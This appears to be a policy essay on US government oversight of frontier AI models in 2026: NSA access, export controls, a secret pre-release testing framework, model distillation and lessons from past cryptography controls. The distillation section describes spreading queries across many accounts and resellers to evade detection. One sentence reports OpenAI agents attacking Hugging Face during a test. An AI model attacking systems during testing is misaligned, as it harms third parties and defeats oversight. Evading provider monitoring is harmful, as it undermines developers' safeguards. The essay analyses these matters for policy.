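The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant, or whether any developer had let the agency use an unreleased model. The difference matters to the NSA because a company can cut off a customer of its own service at any time. It also matters to the public because an agency that only tests a model has less opportunity to misuse it than one that uses it for surveillance. Kosiba said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

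That month the White House told major developers that the new federal testing programme would not include open-weight models. The omission is strange on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if a problem emerges after release. Testing one beforehand would therefore be more valuable than testing a closed model.

Companies are developing their own tests. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which it built with Microsoft and other partners to help developers measure and reduce their models' risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. A related index tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests to check that stronger safeguards don't also block useful work. These tools may help careful developers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further to remove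 its safeguards.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber security defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the government. Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on both models.

The controls barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A French engineer working for an American bank in New York would therefore have lost access. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of each customer's staff.

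The administration cited national security, but the timing is hard to explain from the public evidence. The government had worked with Anthropic on the release of Mythos 5, and it had issued its order on voluntary testing only ten days before it imposed the controls. In mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the company and the administration were discussing whether the government could lift the controls. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored both models. Harris and Cho give no reason for lifting the controls. The government may have obtained new safeguards, or it may have decided that the controls did more harm than good.

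### How the Pentagon's dispute affected the NSA

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The company wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors must stop doing business with it.

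The Pentagon made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation, along with the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, because the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

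The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April despite the designation, and by August it had exceptions to the restrictions, DiMolfetta reports, citing The New York Times. It was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The September ruling left these exceptions in place and the agency dependent on them.

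About a week after the June controls began, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to an unnamed source in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. NSA analysts are American citizens, so the controls did not specifically bar them. They apparently lost the model because Anthropic had withdrawn it from everyone. A second source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

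The Economist's defence editor wrote, citing a US official, that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The same official said that Senator Warner had misunderstood General Rudd when he claimed that the model "broke into" nearly all classified systems. These accounts all come from unnamed people, and they differ on which versions the NSA lost. The controls did at least disrupt the government's own defensive testing, even though they were meant to protect national security.

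Other agencies already had less access. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview but CISA did not. An unnamed person told Nextgov/FCW, in an article carried by Defense One (2026), that the White House cyber office had largely kept agencies' technology chiefs from making decisions about AI models, while private companies used them. The same person described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic.

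An agency that depends on one supplier can lose its best tool in a dispute it did not start. A presidential directive in June told national security agencies to buy from several suppliers. The Pentagon had already agreed by 1 May to use models from eight companies other than Anthropic on its classified systems. Cyber Command is building software that can switch between models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the software should work even if operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model".

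### Who chooses the early users

Anthropic chose the first 50 or so organisations that received Mythos Preview. When it wanted to add another 70, the White House objected. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government. By June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The government could therefore influence who got access before any executive order gave it a role.

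The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the arrangement worked after the order. The company had planned a general release, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners, on 26 June, and told officials who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, helps decide who gets a model early, and determines when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but two weeks earlier it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour a friendly company or give one political party a model before an election. The Center for American Progress is a liberal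 think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay on the site of the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

An article in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the June order couldn't lawfully create a licensing system because it cites no law that would allow one, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is a good reason to think a company could refuse to join the testing programme. The argument is less help to a company that fears export controls, which rest on other laws. A lawsuit might also be too slow to help, since few end within 18 days, which is how long Anthropic's models were unavailable.

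"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on OpenAI, though the evidence that OpenAI gave in out of fear is circumstantial. A normal licensing system is in some ways easier for companies, because it has published criteria, a decision that someone must explain, and a right of appeal.

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary testing framework on time, and its staff went through it with industry the next day. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it.

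In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the review framework to be published. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A large company that has read the framework can plan its releases around the review, which a smaller one can't do. De Mooy's proposed compromise, a public screen with secret tests, would partly meet this objection.

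The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's AISI, which often tests American models before release.

Congress has begun to consider replacing the voluntary system. A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after major changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's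 recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

That deadline would protect companies from the indefinite delay that the current system allows. The bill would also give the NSA more power over models it may want to use itself. The administration prefers what Trump calls "self-policing". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that under the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September, outside auditors check each company's controls and report to a committee of its own board. In response to such proposals, Gottheimer said that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

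### Copying a model through its answers

Restricting who can use a model does not stop other developers from building a similar one, and distillation makes that cheaper. A developer can distill a strong model by training another model on a large number of its answers, without access to its weights. The copy learns mainly what those answers demonstrate, so it usually remains weaker than the original, but its developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error.

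In an advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted information from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the companies avoided detection by sending requests through several cloud providers and through resellers whose systems scramble information about the user.

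Spreading questions across many accounts makes the traffic hard to recognise. If a company sent ten million questions from 100 accounts, each account would send 100,000 and stand out. With 100,000 accounts, each would send only 100, which looks like ordinary use. The agencies therefore advise developers to look for patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share information with cloud providers and resellers.

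They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. But a developer that suspects the wrong customer will give worse answers to someone who is paying for good ones and may be using them to repair software.

Limited releases hinder distillation by restricting who can query the model. Filters that block exploits also keep them out of the distilled model's training data. But both defences are incomplete if hacking skill comes from general programming skill, as Anthropic said it did with Mythos Preview. A distiller could then collect harmless programming answers from a public model and use them to train a model that is better at hacking.

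### What a few months are worth

Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones overall. On cyber tasks, AISI found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. Anthropic estimated in spring that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available in six to 24 months, so the measured lags are near or below the short end of that range. AISI estimates that the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a half to a third as long.

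These are averages over test tasks, and a follower may catch up sooner on one skill than on another. Lags measured between public releases also leave out stronger models that companies have not released. Still, they give a rough idea of how much time a restriction can provide. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, so a comparable open-weight model would appear in early August if the lag were four months, or in early November if it were seven. An organisation that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June would have had between two and five months to find and repair its flaws.

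Whether that is enough depends on how fast the organisation works. Suppose it knows about all its flaws when the restriction begins and always takes the same time to repair half of those that remain:

| Time to repair half the remaining flaws (invented example) | Unrepaired after four months | Unrepaired after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6% | 1% |
| Three months | 40% | 20% |
| One year | 79% | 67% |

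The fast organisation is nearly finished after four months and gains little from three more. The slow one is still exposed even with the extra time. The extra months help the organisation in the middle row most, halving the number of flaws it has left. In practice, an organisation should repair the most dangerous flaws first, which would make the early months more useful than the table suggests.

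Federal agencies now have three days to deal with some serious flaws, so they should be near the top of the table if they meet the deadline. A hospital with old medical equipment may be at the bottom, and some devices can't be updated at all. Money and staff to replace or isolate these old systems would probably help more than restricting the newest model for longer.

Restricting a model gives defenders time to prepare only if they can use it while attackers can't, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing. But the June export controls cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 for 18 days, about a seventh of a four-month lead, while Chinese developers could keep working on their own models.

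## Whether such gains should be treated as dual-use risks

Officials call gains in mathematics and programming dual-use to justify testing models, delaying their release and restricting who can use them. These measures burden people who want the models for ordinary work. The label is accurate, but it also applies to everyday tools such as kitchen knives and spreadsheets. People disagree about whether it is a reason to act before a model has done any harm, and about what action to take.

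### The argument for the label

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The same skill in mathematics or programming serves both attack and defence.
2. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a skill spreads easily once a capable model gets out.
3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting harms.
4. Early notice of a new ability lets defenders act before attackers have it.

Governments and developers should treat large AI gains in mathematics and programming as a security matter before a model's release instead of waiting for an attack.

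There is good evidence that attackers and defenders use the same skill. Google's AI tool CodeMender finds and repairs software flaws. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), a statement to a House subcommittee on Google's behalf, reports that criminals used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into an exploit. They planned to use it on many victims, but Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw first. Some harm from attacks is irreversible, since a company can restore deleted files from a backup but can't recall stolen medical records.

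The argument depends most on the premise about early notice, because the other three show only that a new model might lead to serious harm. If defenders can't do anything useful with a warning, delaying the model only postpones both its benefits and the attacks.

It is at least possible to see such gains coming. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers, told the same hearing that AI models' recent hacking skill fit the existing trend and should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93% in April.

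It is less clear that defenders can use the notice, because a warning achieves little unless someone has time to make the repairs. Jack Cable, whose company Corridor sells security for AI-written code, testified that by 22 May software makers had fixed only 6% of the more than 1,500 flaws that Mythos had found and Anthropic had reported to them. Mythos had been announced a little over six weeks earlier. At that rate, about three-quarters of the flaws would still be open after seven months, when a comparable open-weight model might appear. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were only a few weeks old when Anthropic counted.

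How much advance warning helps defenders also depends on the field. A browser maker can make use of a few weeks' warning, but a bank that has to replace its encryption needs years. With automated AI research, it isn't obvious who the defenders are or what they would do with a warning.

### Whether harmful reasoning can be separated from the rest

A model that practises on problems with checkable answers learns a general way of working. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes reasoning as a behaviour that models learn by imitating successful examples and then refining them. That behaviour is as useful to a codebreaker as to a mathematics student. If harmful reasoning is ordinary reasoning about a harmful problem, a developer can't train one without the other. A government that treated the skill itself as a danger would then have to treat every good mathematics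 tutor as a danger too.

This conclusion fits Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements. Kempt and Lavie don't draw it, since their paper is about what counts as reasoning.

The objection works against any plan to hold back mathematical or programming skill in general, but it has less force against rules about particular tasks. Governments control certain chemicals without restricting who can learn chemistry. Similarly, officials can measure whether a model builds working exploits, and a developer can reserve that use for vetted customers, without a theory of harmful reasoning. *CyberDualEval* found that companies' filters are poor at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and often block harmless analysis that defenders ask for. That is a reason to vet users as well as requests, but it doesn't make testing pointless.

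A harder problem for the dual-use label is that attackers don't need the best model. Joyce says they get results from weaker ones by building a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and directs its work. A rule that applies only to frontier models would not cover those weaker models, and a test without a good harness would underestimate what attackers can do.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

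If better models help defenders at least as much as attackers, slowing their development could make everyone less safe. Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can write one repair for all its customers.

Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the maker and the attackers each find 30. If the searches are independent, the maker will find about nine of the attackers' 30 and miss about 21. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, the maker might find nearly all of the attackers' 30. So the more alike the models are, the more a defender gains by searching first, provided it then repairs the flaws.

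Undiscovered flaws may also become scarce. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that it credited Mythos with finding, after finding 22 with the earlier Opus 4.6. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program far smaller than a browser, reported that Mythos found just one new flaw. Cable calls the evidence mixed.

Meanwhile, AI is producing new software with new flaws. Cable cites a report from GitHub, which hosts code, that people and AI agents were submitting 14 times as much code in 2026 as in 2025. He says his company's customers cut vulnerabilities by 60% when they gave coding agents specific security instructions. If everyone matched that reduction and the amount of code rose 14-fold, there would still be 5.6 times as many new flaws. Much of this code will never run anywhere important, so the increase in danger should be smaller.

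A better long-term defence is to write software in which whole classes of flaw can't occur. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, told the hearing that at least 65% of software vulnerabilities come from programming languages that let a program misuse its memory. Newer languages prevent this automatically. Cable says AI can now help rewrite old programs in weeks for thousands of dollars, work that used to take years and cost millions.

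*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can transform defence but won't do so automatically. It predicts a period of severe vulnerability before organisations adopt the new tools, with small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities the slowest to do so. Joyce likewise says attackers may have the initiative in the short term. Google sells security products and its charitable arm paid for the CSIS report, so Google and CSIS both have a reason to promote AI-based defence, which makes their warnings about the transition more credible.

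Weak organisations may lose the most. A criminal would have no financial reason to break into a small water utility if the attack cost $20,000 in skilled labour and earned $5,000. If a model cut the cost to $500, the attack would become profitable, even though the utility's defences hadn't changed. Meserole expects a shift of this kind.

Defenders could come out ahead after several years and still suffer badly in the meantime, and that interim harm would be enough to justify treating the gains as dual-use risks. If defenders will eventually gain more than attackers, that is a good reason to give them new models early, but it doesn't justify skipping testing.

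### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports what people who work on such threats expected. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected answers from 111 respondents between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

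| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries | 72% ranked it among the top three threats from AI |
| Automated disinformation | 51% ranked it among the top three |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% ranked them among the top three |
| People gradually ceding control to AI | 39% ranked it among the top three |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median probability of 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
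| Risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% expected AI to increase it |

Respondents were optimistic about AI in cyber defence but expected attackers to benefit first, much as Google and CSIS did. They thought the largest gaps in defence were slow responses, inadequate legal frameworks and poor coordination rather than technology. If they are right, a warning will often reach organisations that can't act on it in time.

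Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only about one in four put the probability of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, so many respondents must consider even a risk of a few per cent to be at or above the limit of what they could accept.

The survey is useful evidence of what experienced officials believe, but not of who will gain. Even in a random sample of this size, the 72% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and they may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from AI and called for a pause in 2023, supported the survey. The timing might also have affected the answers, since the survey opened three weeks after Anthropic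 announced Mythos Preview and closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Secrecy and repair

People can't repair a weakness they don't know about. If officials treat AI discoveries as dangerous, they may withhold them from the people who need them most. The government's December warnings about encryption did not name the affected methods, and Geller reported that the warnings caused confusion.

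Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing a discovery when it threatens systems in use and people need time to assess it and prepare. But she opposes slowing the research that leads to such discoveries, because cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempted attacks, and because adversaries may make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so more cryptography would be good for her business. Her distinction between disclosure and research is still useful, since a government could delay publication of an attack without discouraging people from searching for others.

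The harm done by secrecy depends on who has to make the repair. A short period of secrecy works well for most software flaws, because a researcher can tell the software's maker privately. It works poorly for most mathematical flaws, because nobody can privately tell all the organisations that would have to replace a weak encryption method.

Google tried a compromise in March 2026. It claimed to have a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a common public-key method, with 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Experts had thought an attack would need at least 20 times as many, and the record number of logical qubits by July was just under 100. To support the claim without revealing the algorithm, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without showing them why. Goldwasser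 helped invent the technique in the 1980s. Defenders could learn which method to replace and roughly how large a quantum computer would be able to break it.

Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found a mistake in Google's proof system. The team used it to "prove" something impossible, that the attack needed no Toffoli gates (a kind of logical operation). Google fixed the mistake in April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days. Defenders still got the warning they needed. They got less from OpenAI and Anthropic, which confirmed weaknesses in December without naming the affected methods.

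### Developers who profit from alarm

Shares in Anthropic rose 15.5% on Monday, 30 November, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. The rise followed a weekend of rumours about broken encryption, and the company played them down only that evening, according to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. A share price can rise for many reasons, but these events show why people distrust a developer that describes its own product as dangerous. The description advertises the model's power and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

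Alarm about these gains also hurts developers. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview, though a company that wanted only publicity could have made the same claims and sold the model to everyone. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for 18 days.

Distrust of developers is a good reason to have outsiders test their models, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger, because a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false. Academics verified Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and outside cryptographers assessed the lattice papers. Claims about quantum attacks are harder to check. Ryan told the Journal that nobody can simply run such an attack to see if it works, because the necessary computers don't exist.

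### Agencies that also attack

The same distrust applies to the NSA, which evaluates models, uses them and hacks foreign networks. Guariglia objects that an agency that both evaluates models and hacks networks may keep a flaw for spying when it should report it. His example is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows that hackers obtained and then published in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

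AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because others are more likely to find it too. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 2% a month, the flaw has an 89% chance of staying secret for six months. At 15% a month, that falls to 38%. These rates are invented, but the real rate is probably rising.

An agency with an interest in attack might also misjudge a model, either by recommending tight restrictions to keep a useful tool to itself or by playing down a danger to avoid revealing a method it already uses. Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to settle. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, citing The Times, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who noticed that AI companies were publishing a lot of mathematics but nothing on encryption. He thought it likely that they were hiding such results or selling them to the government.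 The companies have since confirmed that they were withholding some, but there is no public evidence that they sold any.

Taking the NSA out of the process would remove the conflict, but also much of the expertise. CSIS instead proposes that the NSA still help to assess models, but that no agency be allowed to keep a vulnerability it discovers during a pre-release review. CSIS reasons that Chinese models are close behind, so a rival might find the same flaw within months, and the government should spend that time on repairs. The rule deals with the worst part of the conflict, though it wouldn't cover flaws the NSA finds later, when it uses the model for its own work. Someone outside the agency would also have to check that it complied.

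### How the US government tried to control cryptography

The US government has tried before to treat a branch of mathematics as a security risk. In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms-export rules by publishing work on encryption or presenting it at international meetings. Meyer wrote as a private member and didn't mention his employer. The NSA said he had acted on his own.

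The letter alarmed universities. That October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers for them at a conference, because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing copies of the paper on RSA while its lawyers studied the rules. Both groups went on to publish. In 1978, lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that it was unconstitutional for the rules to require private researchers to get permission before publishing their ideas.

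The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. Three years earlier, the government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions. Some researchers took part in the review, but academic cryptography continued to grow throughout the 1980s.

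By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. The government investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996. In 1994 the State Department decided that people could freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not a disk containing the code printed in it. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, recalls hearing that many NSA cryptographers kept the book by their desks, although they could not cite it. He thinks the agency both used and feared the book because it made scattered academic work easy to understand.

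Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence, as he would for a weapon. He sued in 1995 with the EFF's help. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court held that computer code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the appeal never produced a binding decision.

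Companies, meanwhile, could easily export encryption only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A computer that tries a billion keys a second takes about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, more than two years for 56-bit keys, and about 10²² years for 128-bit keys. American companies therefore had to sell weak products abroad while foreign competitors sold strong ones. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption of any key length to most countries after a technical review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

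In 2015, about 15 years after the rules were lifted, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The restriction was meant to help American spies, but it was still putting American users at risk.

### Where the comparison holds

The history supports Goldwasser's view that governments can't contain mathematics for long. Foreign programmers could read the same papers and write the same software, just as foreign developers can now train similar models. The history also shows that restrictions can hurt defenders, and that the agency advising on them may have interests of its own. Strong encryption protected American companies but made the NSA's spying harder.

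Pre-publication review does not carry over well to a model that makes discoveries itself. An official who reviewed a paper in 1981 could read the whole discovery, but a model's reviewers can only sample its abilities. They may miss some, including one that leads to a discovery next year when someone asks a question they never thought of. Review could still work for a particular result that a model has already produced, as when Anthropic sent its lattice papers to the government and outside cryptographers before release.

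Encryption is mainly a defensive tool. Schneier notes that its mathematics greatly favours the defender, since each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work but adds little to the user's. Hacking skill doesn't inherently favour either side. The encryption controls of the 1990s kept protection from people who wanted it, whereas limits on a model that builds exploits could also keep those exploits from criminals. The failure of the encryption controls therefore doesn't prove that every control on AI will do more harm than good.

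Control may also be more feasible now. In 1977 anyone could do cryptography with little equipment, while only a few companies can train frontier models, and they can refuse a customer. Refusing has no effect if the customer can use a similar open-weight model instead. It is unclear whether *Bernstein* would help a developer who wanted to publish weights. A court could decide that weights are not speech, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

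The risk also depends on when the gains arrive. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that there could be no better time for AI to become good at public attacks on encryption, because the world was already choosing and installing new methods. Weaknesses found now are easier to fix than those found after everyone has switched. Green made an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key cryptography relies on, because there would then be nothing to switch to.

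### Testing, delay and restricted access

People who accept the dual-use label can still disagree about policy. A government might test a model, delay its release, or restrict who can use it, and the case for each policy depends on different facts.

| Policy | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Testing | The tests detect dangerous abilities, and somebody can act on the results |
| Delayed release | Defenders gain more from the delay than the public loses by waiting |
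| Restricted access | Somebody can pick suitable users, and everyone else lacks an equivalent model |

Software is easy to copy, which is a strong reason to test an open-weight model before its release. It also weakens the case for lasting restrictions on closed models, since others will soon publish something similar. If defenders gain more than attackers, as some claim, restricting access keeps useful tools from people who need them, but it would still be right to test what a model can do.

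CSIS would require a government review of every new model trained with more than a set amount of computing. It thinks 30 days is enough for the review and wants a high bar for delaying a release any longer. Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but most organisations can't repair their systems in that time. A delay long enough for repairs therefore needs a separate argument from the one for testing.

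The EFF opposes government-ordered delays. Guariglia says companies should not need permission to release models, and that officials should deal with the risk by securing their own systems and reporting the flaws they know about. Cable takes the models' hacking ability very seriously but thinks it is "generally futile" to restrict what they can do. He instead wants Congress to give billions of dollars to a non-profit that would repair and maintain the open-source software that much of the economy depends on.
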